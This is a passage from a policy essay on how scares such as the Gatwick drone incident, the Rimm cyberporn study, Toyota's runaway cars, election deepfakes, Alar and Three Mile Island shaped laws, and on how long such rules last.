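The government tightened its drone rules without waiting to find out. The UK government's *New extended drone no-fly zone in place from today* (2019) announced that, from 13 March 2019, it was illegal to fly a drone within 5 kilometres of an airport without permission, up from 1 kilometre previously.

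Most of the other measures were coming anyway. The government had legislated for a register of drone users in 2018, as the technology lawyers' society SCL noted in *Extended no-fly zone for drones around airports in force from March* (2019). In July 2018 the government also opened a wider consultation on drones, and Grayling's January statement was its response, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard in *Take off for further drone regulations*. The consultation covered enforcement, so the new police powers he promised were not a sudden idea either. Parliament took until 2021 to pass them.

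The wider zone, by contrast, was the only "surprise" in the government's response, according to the model flyers' association, BMFA. The air traffic controllers' guild, GATCO, had asked for a wider zone during the consultation and for some time before. It based its concern about drones on 81 reports of aircraft coming too close to one in the first eleven months of 2018. The trade magazine Business Airport International described the 1-kilometre limit as a first step that the government reconsidered after December's disruption. This evidence suggests that the Gatwick disruption led ministers to quickly adopt an idea that already existed.

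Dr McKenna, a specialist at the University of Kent, thought the zone was unlikely to have prevented the incident. Anyone prepared to fly illegally over a runway would presumably ignore a larger restricted area too. In the University of Kent's *Expert comment new drone rules would not have prevented Gatwick incident*, he said the zone would still keep some drones farther from airports, because manufacturers programme many of them to stay out of restricted areas. The rule may therefore protect aircraft from careless hobbyists, who worried the controllers, more than from the saboteur in the story. The zone will reach ten years in force only in March 2029, so it is too early to call it a durable rule.

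### Why rules outlive their stories

The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens to major American reforms after they become law. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that laws tend to last when they give organised groups a stake in them and lead people to make investments that are costly to reverse. It also helps if the law weakens its opponents. He doesn't think opinion polls taken when a law passes reliably predict its future. If he is right, the size of a scare may help to get a rule adopted but is little help in predicting how long the rule will last.

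The Comics Code fits this account well. Editors and artists learned to work within it, and many publishers of horror comics, who had the most reason to fight it, went out of business or changed what they sold. Drone manufacturers that have programmed the wider zone into their products have less reason to campaign for a smaller one. NSDD-145, by contrast, alarmed Congress by giving an intelligence agency new powers, and few people outside that agency had a reason to defend it.

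Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked how long all 2,059 federal domestic programmes enacted in the United States between 1971 and 2003 lasted. Patashnik reports they found that a programme in its first ten years has a 4–5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially, and about a 1% chance of ending outright. About 15% end within 20 years. Programmes that last beyond their first ten years are much more likely to continue unchanged.

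With a 1% risk of ending each year, about 90% of programmes survive ten years, so an American programme can usually last that long without being especially good. The yearly risk of either ending or changing substantially is 4–5%, which means that between a third and two-fifths of programmes will have done one or the other within the decade. These figures come from federal programmes, many of which need money every year. Bans cost the treasury little and don't need an annual budget, so they might last even longer, but the study did not test that.

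According to the summary in Good Authority's *The policy consequences of the 2010 election*, the probability that a programme ends doubles when the party that enacted it loses 10% of its seats in Congress, and falls by 80% when that party gains 10%. But the risk is only about 1% a year, so doubling it raises it to about 2%.

In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied major laws that Congress repealed between 1877 and 2012. They found that repeal was most likely when a united majority party had just returned to power after a long absence. The Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 were the clearest example. In the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity roughly tripled the chance of repeal.

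Repeal is harder than it looks because its supporters have so little to bargain with. Sponsors of a new bill can soften a clause or add a project for a wavering member's district, but supporters of repeal can usually offer only a return to the situation before the law passed. The people who benefit from the law also know exactly what they would lose. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa reports that he and Birkhead sorted 60 years of bills into five types and found that repeals were the least likely to become law. Repeal was most likely within ten years of a law's passage and much less likely after that.

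Ragusa also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they are defective. He thinks the party that created a law will defend it even when changing it would produce a better one, because giving way would hand its rivals a victory. Exposing a false story may therefore not remove the rule it prompted, since a poor justification doesn't seem to be what gets laws repealed. The finding comes from large and contentious repeals, so it may not apply to small corrections that nobody fought over.

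Laws that follow a scare may be even harder to repeal if the scare frightened both parties. Patashnik notes that Ragusa and Birkhead found that a law with support from both parties is less likely to be repealed than one passed by a single party with the same number of votes. A Democratic House and a Republican Senate passed the 1986 computer crime law, so neither party could campaign against it as the other's mistake.

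Rules that a president makes alone are easier to remove than laws. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, which a *Mission: Impossible* film had reportedly encouraged, with a signature. Repealing a law takes another vote in the legislature, and usually nobody is required to hold one. Nor do ministers have to reconsider decisions that relied on a study when a journal retracts it. Kenya's government commissioned a review but did not release the results. Superfund similarly outlasted the discredited health studies from Love Canal.

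A legislature can force a review by putting an expiry date in the law. The people who want to keep the rule must then find a majority, rather than those who want to end it. This also puts sound rules at risk, because a policy may need at least a decade to build enough support to survive, according to Patashnik.

### Whether a lasting rule is a good one

How long these rules lasted is not a sign of their quality. The Comics Code lasted longest and had some of the worst evidence behind it. NSDD-145 followed a fictional story but rested on well-founded warnings, and Congress overrode it after about three years because of who was in charge, not because the danger was imaginary.

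The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a harder test because it clearly addressed a real hazard, and few people now would want hacking to be legal. It is the strongest candidate for a useful rule left by a scare. In *Cybercrime and the Law*, the Congressional Research Service called Congress "prescient" for passing a law against computer crime when, by one measure, only 8% of American households had a computer.

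The 1984 law covered three fairly narrow offences, but Congress broadened it in 1996, 2001, 2002 and 2008, as the defence lawyers' association NACDL describes in *CFAA Background*. One offence originally protected financial records. After 1996 it covered information of any kind, as long as the conduct involved communication across state or national borders, and a person could commit it merely by reading the information. As more computers went online, the same wording applied to more of ordinary life.

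The law also punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and federal appeals courts disagreed about what that meant. Some thought it covered only people who broke into parts of a system that were closed to them, while others thought it also covered people who used information they were allowed to see for a forbidden purpose. On the second reading, an employee who checked football scores on an office computer against company policy might be committing a federal crime.

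Attempts in Congress to narrow the law failed, including a 2013 bill sponsored by Senator Ron Wyden. As a young congressman, Wyden had suggested after hearing Neal Patrick that computer courses might need to teach ethics.

The Supreme Court settled the question in *Van Buren v. United States* on 3 June 2021, 38 years to the day after *WarGames* opened. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid password and permission to use the database, but not for this purpose. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not violated the Act, because the information was in a part of the system that he was entitled to enter. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the government's reading would make it a crime to send personal emails from work. John Roberts, who wrote the 1984 White House memo and was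 by then Chief Justice, joined the dissent.

For 35 years after the 1986 Act passed, nobody could be sure how much ordinary behaviour it made criminal. The Act's survival was not evidence that Congress had got the wording right. The correction came because one defendant appealed his conviction, and did not depend on whether hackers had ever been as dangerous as they seemed in 1983.

The narrower law also has a drawback. The House science subcommittee concluded in 1984 that authorized users were the biggest concern, and Van Buren was an authorized user. Since the ruling, prosecutors who want to punish someone like him have to find another law.

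## When the rules are struck down or never pass

The Supreme Court narrowed the 1986 computer crime law but left it in force. But it struck down the main provisions of the Communications Decency Act, the first federal law against indecency on the internet, less than 17 months after President Bill Clinton signed it on 8 February 1996. The dates don't quite fit the common claim that a discredited study of online pornography led to that law, just as they don't quite fit the claim that *WarGames* led to the computer crime laws.

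### The cyberporn study

Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, set out to measure the pornography that people were obtaining by computer. The *Georgetown Law Journal* published his study in the summer of 1995. *Time* magazine was the first to report on it, in a "Cyberporn" issue dated 3 July that reached newsstands on 26 June. The most widely remembered figure was 83.5%.

That was the share of pornographic pictures among the images on Usenet, a large collection of public discussion boards. Most of Usenet was text, and Rimm had concentrated on the groups set aside for image files, where people mainly posted pictures. By his own count, pornographic image files made up only about 3% of Usenet messages, and Usenet carried 11.5% of internet traffic. That July, Wordyard (1995) pointed out that *Time* had printed both numbers without multiplying them. Their product is less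 than half of 1%. Rimm replied, fairly, that pictures take up far more space than text. Measured by volume of data, the newsgroups with pornographic pictures carried about 2.5% of internet traffic.

The study's other big number, 917,410, was the count of files listed by commercial "adult" bulletin boards, which customers dialled directly and which mostly had no connection to the internet. According to the news service ClariNews (1995), customers had to prove they were over 18 and pay for each image. Rimm's team used software to sort the boards' written descriptions and looked at only about 10,000 of the pictures. Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, compared the study's approach to judging all print by the adult bookshops of Times Square.

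On the day the magazine appeared, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, combined the two numbers. According to the Congressional Record's *Cyberporn* (1995), he told the Senate that the university had surveyed 900,000 images, all on the internet, and found 83.5% of them pornographic. He stressed that the work came from Carnegie Mellon, not a religious organisation, and put the *Time* article into the record.

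The *Washington Post* ran an article on possible flaws in the study two days after the cover appeared, according to an index of press coverage kept by EFF (2003). Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University posted a long critique online, which a publisher later reprinted as *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws* (Hoffman and Novak, 1995). Hoffman blamed *Time* for Grassley's mistake. Within three weeks, *Time* was reporting on the controversy.

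Other critics, on an early online forum, found that Rimm had also written a handbook advising pornographers on how to make money, and he soon disappeared from public view. EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes* accused the magazine of knowingly leaving out his earlier publicity stunts. Twenty years later, in *Finding Marty Rimm*, Elmer-DeWitt (2015), who wrote the cover story, called it by far the worst of his career. He had sensed the problem while writing it but was afraid of losing the cover.

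A similar, earlier study by Rimm had a more lasting result. In 1983 his school newspaper in Atlantic City published his survey of 1,120 students, which found that 64% had gambled in the casinos. Casino operators complained that the survey was flawed. According to Elmer-DeWitt, New Jersey raised its gambling age from 18 to 21 anyway, and it is still 21 today.

### The Senate votes first

Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, introduced the Communications Decency Act on 1 February 1995, according to an EFF timeline. The Senate voted 84 to 16 to attach a version of it to a large telecommunications bill on 14 June, 12 days before *Time*'s cover story appeared.

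Exon did use shocking material to win votes. The Congressional Record (1995) describes a "blue book" of pornographic pictures that he invited colleagues to inspect at his desk. Exon told the Senate that the pictures had been copied from the internet the week before, and Godwin (1995) says they came from Deen Kaplan, an officer of an anti-pornography coalition, though Elmer-DeWitt remembers the book as a folder of Rimm's findings. Exon probably started work on the problem before Rimm could have influenced him. He said in June 1995 that he had begun a year earlier, while Carnegie Mellon restricted some newsgroups in late 1994, reportedly after Rimm showed officials his first results.

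Exon said the "heart and soul" of his amendment was extending existing rules on indecent telephone calls and mail to computers. The amendment threatened up to two years in prison for anyone who knowingly made indecent material available to a minor. Senator Russ Feingold warned that this could silence adults, since nobody posting on a public board could know who would read the message. He predicted trouble in the courts, which allow limits on adult speech only if no less restrictive method would work. One possible alternative was software that parents could already buy to block sexual material.

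Senator Patrick Leahy proposed an alternative in which the Justice Department would study the problem and report within 150 days, and Congress would then act quickly on its recommendations. The department wanted a comprehensive review first and had constitutional doubts about an earlier draft of Exon's proposal. The Christian Coalition wrote to senators that the problem "requires action, not more study". The US Chamber of Commerce also backed Exon, because his latest draft protected businesses from liability for what other people posted.

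On 4 August the House instead adopted an amendment by Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, which became Section 230 of the communications law. It protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post and many over what the services remove. The final Act contained both Exon's criminal provisions and Section 230. The American Civil Liberties Union and others sued on the day Clinton signed it, as Mondaq notes.

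### From Reno to Paxton

In *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court (1997) held that the indecency provisions violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Congress had not defined "indecent", and the law suppressed a great deal that adults had a right to say to each other. The government had not shown that filtering software would work less well than the provisions. Justice John Paul Stevens also noted that Congress had made no detailed findings. None of the nine justices voted to uphold the provisions in full. The ban on sending obscene material, which the First Amendment does not protect, stayed in force, and so did Section 230.

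Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, which covered only commercial websites and material harmful to minors. Courts blocked it before it took effect, and in 2004 the Supreme Court kept it blocked by five votes to four. A third law, the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000, required public libraries that took certain federal money to install filters. The Court upheld it by six votes to three, according to Oyez (2002), an archive of Supreme Court cases. It is still in force, which makes it a durable rule.

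The states returned to the problem in the 2020s. A 2023 Texas law requires commercial websites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Only one legislator voted against it. The Supreme Court upheld the law six to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) and noted that at least 21 other states had similar laws.

Justice Clarence Thomas, who had joined the *Reno* opinion, wrote for the majority. He reasoned that the earlier laws had banned speech between adults, whereas Texas required only proof of age. The Court therefore used a less demanding test, under which the state did not have to choose the least restrictive method. He also thought the internet of the 1990s was a poor guide to the present. In 1999, two in five American households had internet access, mostly through slow telephone connections. By 2024,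 95% of teenagers had access to a smartphone. The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* calls the result surprising because the Court had applied the stricter test in earlier cases on much the same question.

### Did the discredited study delay regulation?

Godwin, who helped discredit the study, makes the strongest case that it mattered. In *Why Rimm Mattered* (1997), published the day after the *Reno* decision, he argued that the law could easily have survived if Rimm had not been exposed. Grassley had introduced a second, very similar bill in early June 1995 and planned a hearing for 24 July with Rimm as the star witness. Godwin thought the real purpose was to create a record of findings, because judges tend to defer to Congress on facts. After the study was discredited, the bill stalled. The Judiciary Committee held a one-day hearing without Rimm, and two years later Stevens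 mentioned the missing findings in *Reno*.

Godwin is right that the missing record counted against the law. But he had spent two years fighting both Rimm and the Act, so he had some reason to think the fight had been decisive. The law's other faults would have remained even with extensive testimony. Congress wrote findings into the 1998 law and drafted it more narrowly, but it still lost in court, though by only one vote.

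There is little sign that embarrassment over Rimm's study made Congress more cautious. Congress passed the Communications Decency Act seven months after the rebuttals and two more laws on the subject by the end of 2000. The study probably made little difference to whether Congress acted.

The hurry may have done more damage than the false figure. *Reno* set a precedent that later lawmakers had to work around, and a federal judge initially blocked the Texas law partly because filtering software would restrict adults less. Congress might have avoided that precedent if it had accepted the study Leahy proposed and written a narrower law. Congress might also have found that no good law was possible yet. The trial court in *Reno* found no effective way to check anyone's age in a newsgroup or chat room, and most non-commercial websites could not afford to check. Some of the 28-year delay before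 *Paxton* was therefore due to the limits of the technology.

### Toyota's runaway cars

On 28 August 2009 a Lexus sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing an off-duty highway patrol officer, Mark Saylor, and three members of his family. One of them had phoned the emergency services from the car, and news programmes played the recording. Investigators found that a floor mat made for another model had probably trapped the accelerator pedal.

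Toyota recalled millions of vehicles because of floor mats and then, in January 2010, millions because of pedals that could stick. Some drivers and safety campaigners suspected that faulty electronics were also opening the throttle. At a House hearing in February, David Gilbert, who taught automotive technology at Southern Illinois University, testified that he had made a Toyota surge without its computer recording a fault. He had rewired the pedal circuit, and Toyota's consultants said the same rewiring worked on other companies' cars. ABC News, which had broadcast his demonstration, admitted that its report included a shot of a rev counter filmed in a parked car.

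Democrats in both chambers introduced a Motor Vehicle Safety Act that spring. It would have raised fines, required crash data recorders and made carmakers fit a brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals. Committees in the House and Senate approved their versions by June. Neither chamber held a final vote, and the bills expired when that Congress ended in early January 2011.

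The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had meanwhile asked NASA to examine the electronics. On 8 February 2011 the agencies reported finding no electronic fault that could have caused the dangerous high-speed incidents. NASA's engineers added that this did not prove no such fault existed. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was less careful and announced that "the verdict is in".

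The electronic part of the story remains disputed, though in 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after hearing expert testimony about defects in its software. The mechanical part was true, and worse than Toyota had disclosed. In 2014 the company agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation and admitted misleading customers about the mats and pedals.

The bill had already failed when the NASA report came out, so the report can't have caused its defeat. An early NHTSA briefing in August 2010 may have contributed, since it suggested that many of the drivers in the crashes under study had never touched the brake. But carmakers had also lobbied against parts of the bill, and the recalls were no longer major news by then. Congress revived some of the bill's provisions in a 2012 transport law, which roughly doubled the maximum fine and required NHTSA to study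 vehicle electronics.

NHTSA proposed a brake-override rule in 2012 and withdrew it in 2019, when manufacturers were already fitting the device to nearly all new cars. As with the Comics Code, an industry changed its products after alarming hearings that led to no law. The device is useful whether or not the electronics were at fault, because it also helps a driver whose pedal is stuck under a mat. But no federal rule requires carmakers to include it.

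### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

A deepfake is a realistic but fake recording or image made with AI. The fear that deepfakes would decide elections led to laws before there was much evidence on whether they would. Texas and California passed the first in 2019. In January 2024, phone calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice urged thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. By 2025, the campaign group Public Citizen had counted 28 states with laws on election deepfakes.

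The calls were real, but the larger prediction did not come true in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political deepfakes that *Wired* magazine had collected from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, such as those a campaign made to translate a candidate's speech. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the American result, but warned that they had little data on how voters behaved.

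These studies can't show that the laws were needless. The laws may have deterred some people, though the studies covered many places without such laws. A fake that only a few thousand people hear could also affect a close local race without showing up in national figures.

California's newer laws began with a video that the satirist Christopher Kohls posted in July 2024, a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an imitation of her voice. Elon Musk shared it without the parody label. Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws that went well beyond the one from 2019. The first let candidates and others sue people who spread deceptive election content in the months around a vote. The second required large platforms to remove or label such content.

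Kohls sued at once. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and in August 2025 he struck it down under the First Amendment. He threw out the platform law the same month because it conflicted with Section 230. That section comes from the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that followed an earlier technology scare, and it survived *Reno*. Mendez's rulings did not affect a third California law, which requires political committees to disclose their use of AI in advertisements.

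### Should crisis laws expire?

The best-developed argument about laws like these comes from finance. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued that several of its main requirements had little support in existing research. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), she argued more generally that legislators in a crisis have to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt existing proposals that often fit the problem badly. Because the American system makes such mistakes hard to undo, she proposed that these laws expire after a set number of years unless Congress reviews the evidence and renews them.

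John Coffee of Columbia Law School replied the same year in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, named after the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He agrees that reform comes after crises but thinks it could hardly come at any other time. Banks are few and well organised, and each has a lot at stake, while millions of investors have little reason to follow the details. Only a crisis gets enough of them to pay attention. Once they lose interest, the industry presses the regulators again, and enforcement weakens. An expiry date would give the industry a guaranteed chance to get rid of the rules after most investors had stopped paying attention.

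In Kingdon's terms, Romano thinks lawmakers adopt the wrong proposal while the policy window is open, and Coffee worries about what happens after it closes. Coffee's concern applies even when a law isn't repealed, and Ragusa found that repeal is rare. Sarbanes–Oxley, for example, required companies to have an outside auditor check their financial controls, but regulators kept postponing the requirement for small companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

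Romano's account of bad design fits the Communications Decency Act very well. Exon took rules written for telephones and applied them to a network on which anyone could address everyone, and the Senate rejected the proposal to study the problem first. But the bad provisions were not hard to undo, because a court struck them down long before any likely expiry date. An expiry date would have mattered more for Section 230, which passed in the same rush. Internet companies came to depend on it and would have had to fight for its renewal. Whether that would have been good depends on one's view of Section 230.

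The Toyota bill fits Coffee's argument better. The bill had momentum during the televised hearings but lost it within months, before the investigators had finished. Romano could answer that it made sense to wait for NASA. That was true for new rules on electronics, but it was a weaker reason to delay the brake override, since pedals were already known to stick.

California tried Romano's remedy, an expiry date, on deepfakes. Its 2019 law was due to expire at the start of 2023, but in 2022 the legislature extended it to 2027. Coffee would have feared that industry would use the deadline to kill the law, but it did not. The deadline also didn't produce the sober second look that Romano wants. An expiry date helps only if somebody has learned something by the time it arrives, and the best evidence on election deepfakes came only after 2024, when Newsom had already signed the broader laws.

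Romano and Coffee were not writing about speech, which limits how far their argument applies here. Bank rules rarely raise First Amendment problems, so the two professors could concentrate on legislators, regulators and lobbyists. Judges decided whether the indecency and deepfake laws survived, and the plaintiffs included a satirist and civil liberties groups as well as companies. A rule on what an AI system may say or show would face the same kind of court challenge. A rule on how a company tests its brakes or its AI models is less vulnerable to such challenges and more vulnerable to the lobbying that Coffee describes.

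## How opponents turn an exaggerated scare against regulation

Lobbyists can fight a rule more easily if they can point to an earlier alarm that went too far. The backlash usually begins when a scare costs an organised group money. The group looks for a mistake in the story and often finds one. Its allies repeat the mistake until the name of the episode comes to mean "false alarm", then bring it up whenever somebody proposes a rule about a similar danger. With Alar, a chemical used on apples, this process took about seven years.

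### The apple scare of 1989

Growers used Alar to keep apples on the tree longer and improve their colour. When processors heated treated apples to make juice or sauce, some of the Alar turned into UDMH, a chemical also used as rocket fuel. Studies in the 1970s found tumours in mice given either substance.

The EPA began a special review of Alar in 1984 and was ready to act the next year, but its scientific advisers thought the animal studies were too weak to support a numerical estimate of the risk. The agency asked for better studies and lowered the legal limit on residues in the meantime. Some businesses and states did not wait for those studies. According to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, three years before the scare Gerber, Heinz and Beech-Nut stopped using treated apples in baby food, several supermarket chains refused to stock them, and Maine and Massachusetts restricted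 Alar's use.

By January 1989 the EPA had early results from new studies by Uniroyal, the maker of Alar. The agency estimated that residues in food would cause about 49 extra cancers per million people over a lifetime, according to its Federal Register notice of October 1992. It normally accepted a risk of one in a million. On 1 February 1989 it announced that it had started proceedings to take Alar off the market, though it thought growers could keep using the chemical for another 18 months without unreasonable risk.

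Later that month the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, published *Intolerable Risk*, a study of 23 farm chemicals in foods that young children often eat. The group estimated that eight of them would eventually give cancer to about one preschool child in 4,000. It says in *All About Alar* that Alar and UDMH topped its list.

On 26 February, CBS's *60 Minutes* aired a segment based on the study, and about 40 million people watched. *Auvil v. CBS 60 MINUTES* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Washington, 1992), an early ruling in the lawsuit that followed, reprints the transcript and describes the opening shot of a red apple with a skull and crossbones on it. The reporter, Ed Bradley, called Alar "the most potent cancer-causing agent in our food supply". Jack Moore, the EPA's acting head, agreed on camera that Alar should go, but he disagreed with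 NRDC about the size of the risk and how fast to act.

Shoppers stopped buying apples, and some schools stopped serving them. In March the EPA and two other federal agencies announced that there was no imminent hazard and urged schools to keep serving apples. The trial judge put the losses to growers and others in the apple business at perhaps $75 million. The industry's estimate, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *1989 News Events in Review*, was more than $250 million. Some growers lost their homes. Growers said that only about 10% of Washington State's apples had Alar on them, but shoppers couldn't tell which, so the boycott hit growers who had never used it.

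Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for food crops in June. In November, the EPA announced in *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989) that it would grant the company's request to cancel those uses. Bradley had told viewers that the normal process could take five years, so the scare probably got Alar out of the food supply some years sooner. But the EPA had already decided before the broadcast to remove it.

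### How wrong the story was

Alar's defenders had two good complaints. The first was that the scare made the risk seem urgent. The estimates were for a lifetime of eating residues, so a parent had no reason to pour away that morning's juice. Even Negin, in *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real*, a 1996 defence of the broadcast, concedes that viewers confused a long-term cumulative threat with an immediate one.

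The second complaint was about the number. One child in 4,000 is 250 in a million, about five times the EPA's figure. But NRDC's figure covered eight chemicals and young children, while the EPA's covered one chemical and the whole population. That distinction soon got lost, and Education Week (1989), a newspaper for schools, attributed NRDC's figure to Alar alone. Moore said that NRDC's estimates were up to 100 times higher than his agency's. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, which takes NRDC's side, replies that the group used a 1985 government survey of what people ate, while the EPA used one from 1977. Preschool children ate 30% more fruit in the newer survey, though it had a smaller sample.

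The government erred in the opposite direction by underestimating exposure to the chemical. In March the EPA said that growers treated 5% or less of the crop. In May it raised its estimate to 15%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical* reported.

Some critics deny that there was any danger. The American Council on Science and Health (2009), a group that Negin says took money from Uniroyal, stresses that the mice in the 1970s studies received several times the highest dose they could tolerate. Uniroyal made a similar objection to the later studies. The EPA answered that many of the mice had died from ruptured tumours, not poisoning, and that the results at low and high doses were consistent. But rats developed only a few tumours, in one sex and at fairly high doses. The agency based its final calculation on male mice, which gave a higher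 estimate than females did.

The EPA's figure was therefore cautious, and the true risk could have been much lower. Cox warned against treating this kind of estimate as a known harm. Still, when the agency repeated the calculation with the final data in 1992, it again judged the 1989 risk unreasonable. The Alar story is best described as overstated. The EPA considered the chemical's risk too high, but it was not an emergency.

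### The lawsuit and the food-disparagement laws

In November 1990 eleven growers sued CBS, NRDC and NRDC's public relations firm on behalf of about 4,700 others. The trial judge accepted that the broadcast was in effect about every apple in the country. But to win, the growers had to prove that the broadcast was false, and their main evidence was that nobody had studied Alar's effects on people.

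In *Auvil v. CBS 60 Minutes* (1995), the Ninth Circuit held that this was not enough. Scientists routinely use animal tests to estimate human risks, and the growers had not shown that anything was wrong with the tests. The growers also asked the court to judge the segment's overall message instead of its individual statements. The judges refused, partly because a broadcaster could never predict what message a jury might find. The Supreme Court left the decision in place in April 1996.

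CBS and NRDC had won, but the ruling did not establish that the broadcast was fair. The growers objected mainly to the impression left by the skull and crossbones, and the court had declined to consider impressions.

The growers' side did much better in the press than in court. Negin searched a database for articles from January 1995 to mid-July 1996 that mentioned both "Alar" and "scare", and found more than 160 references. Roughly 80 articles took a position on whether Alar had been dangerous, and all but a handful presented the scare as groundless. One, in the *Des Moines Register*, repeated without challenge an industry claim that a child would have to eat as many as 800 apples a day for several years to come to harm. The EPA had called the idea that only a huge exposure was risky "nonsense". About a dozen mentions came in reviews and opinion pieces on *Our Stolen Future*, a book about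 chemicals that may disrupt hormones, so writers were already using Alar against an unrelated warning.

This may have been the result of a campaign. John Stauber, who edited a newsletter critical of the public relations industry, told Negin that food companies had set out to convince journalists that the scare was a hoax. NRDC says the apple industry hired a public relations agency and ran advertisements that it later admitted were untrue. Both sources are hostile to the industry, but it plainly had the motive and the money. Reporters may not have needed much persuading, since Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade can spread reassurance as well as fear. Testimony to Congress by the film star Meryl Streep had made the Alar episode easy to remember, and each article that called it a false alarm gave the next reporter a reason to do the same.

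The growers' defeat in court also led to new laws. By 1996 at least twelve states had passed food-disparagement laws, which let producers sue people who spread unproven claims that a perishable food is unsafe. The usual count is now thirteen. Under several of these laws, a claim counts as false if it lacks reliable scientific support, which is easier to show than what the growers had to prove against CBS. Colorado's governor, Roy Romer, vetoed one such bill because he feared it would inhibit debate about health.

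Food-disparagement laws leave existing safety rules in place but make it riskier to give a warning, and the risk is greatest when the evidence is still incomplete, as it was for Alar in 1985. A television network can afford to defend itself against a lawsuit for five years, but a local campaign group may decide to say nothing. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody can count the warnings that such groups never gave.

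### The pesticide law of 1996

Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act without opposition in the summer of 1996, just as Negin was finishing his count. If the backlash had worked as its organisers hoped, Congress would have been reluctant to regulate pesticides.

Until then, when the EPA set limits on pesticide residues, it had to weigh a pesticide's risks against benefits such as an adequate and economical food supply. The new law required it to find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure to the residue, with particular attention to children, and to reassess every existing limit. The Act is still in force 30 years later.

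NRDC helped write the Act and regards it as a result of *Intolerable Risk*. This view has some support, because in 1993 the National Academy of Sciences reported that children are more vulnerable than adults to pesticides in food, which had been NRDC's central point. But Congress had asked for that report in 1988, before the broadcast.

The pesticide industry also had a reason to want a new law. Since 1958 a provision called the Delaney Clause had banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, however small the risk. In 1992 a court ordered the EPA to apply it literally to pesticide residues in processed food, and manufacturers stood to lose many products. The 1996 Act freed residues from the Delaney Clause in exchange for the new standard. Elizabeth Whelan, president of the American Council on Science and Health, cited that part of the Act as evidence that even the government was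 abandoning the thinking behind the Alar scare.

Both sides could therefore claim the same law. The scare probably helped by making children's diets a political issue, but the bargain depended on the Academy's report and the court order. The backlash had shaped what people took "Alar" to mean, but it did not stop the next major rule. By 1996 the apple growers had no particular reason to fight that rule, because their sales had recovered. The president of their trade association had told the *New York Times* in 1990 that losing Alar was "not a major catastrophe for growers".

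### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault, made worse by broken equipment and operators' mistakes, melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. Officials contradicted each other, and about 140,000 people left the area, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy. The reactor released a negligible amount of radiation.

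The failures inside the plant warranted the alarm, although the harm outside it did not. A commission appointed by President Carter prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change operator training, emergency planning and control room design. The industry also set up and funded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which compares plants with each other and puts pressure on the weak ones.

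Power companies and apple growers thus reacted differently to a scare. An apple grower could recover by persuading shoppers that the danger had never existed. This would not work for a power company, because its own reactor might be next, and another accident at any reactor would hurt every company that owned one. It had more to gain from making its competitors safer than from mocking the people who had fled.

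The reforms appear to have worked, though other changes may have contributed. American reactors ran at an average of less than 60% of capacity around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, which suggests better maintenance and fewer emergency shutdowns. No American plant has had a comparable accident since.

The new rules were also expensive. Builders had to redesign half-finished plants at a time of very high interest rates. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and the NRC approved no new ones until 2012. The accident was only part of the reason. Utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed after the oil crisis. Construction costs were already climbing, and the new rules raised them further. Some of the harm fell on people who were unaware of it, because utilities burned more coal than they would have with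 more reactors, and air pollution from coal kills people.

The federal government has recently loosened its approach to nuclear power. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, cut fees for companies seeking to license advanced reactors. It also required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One directed the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk.

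Some of this sounds like a delayed backlash against the scare of 1979. In his order on the NRC, Trump complained that the commission had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without regard to the cost. The industry had been saying much the same about the post-accident rules for decades.

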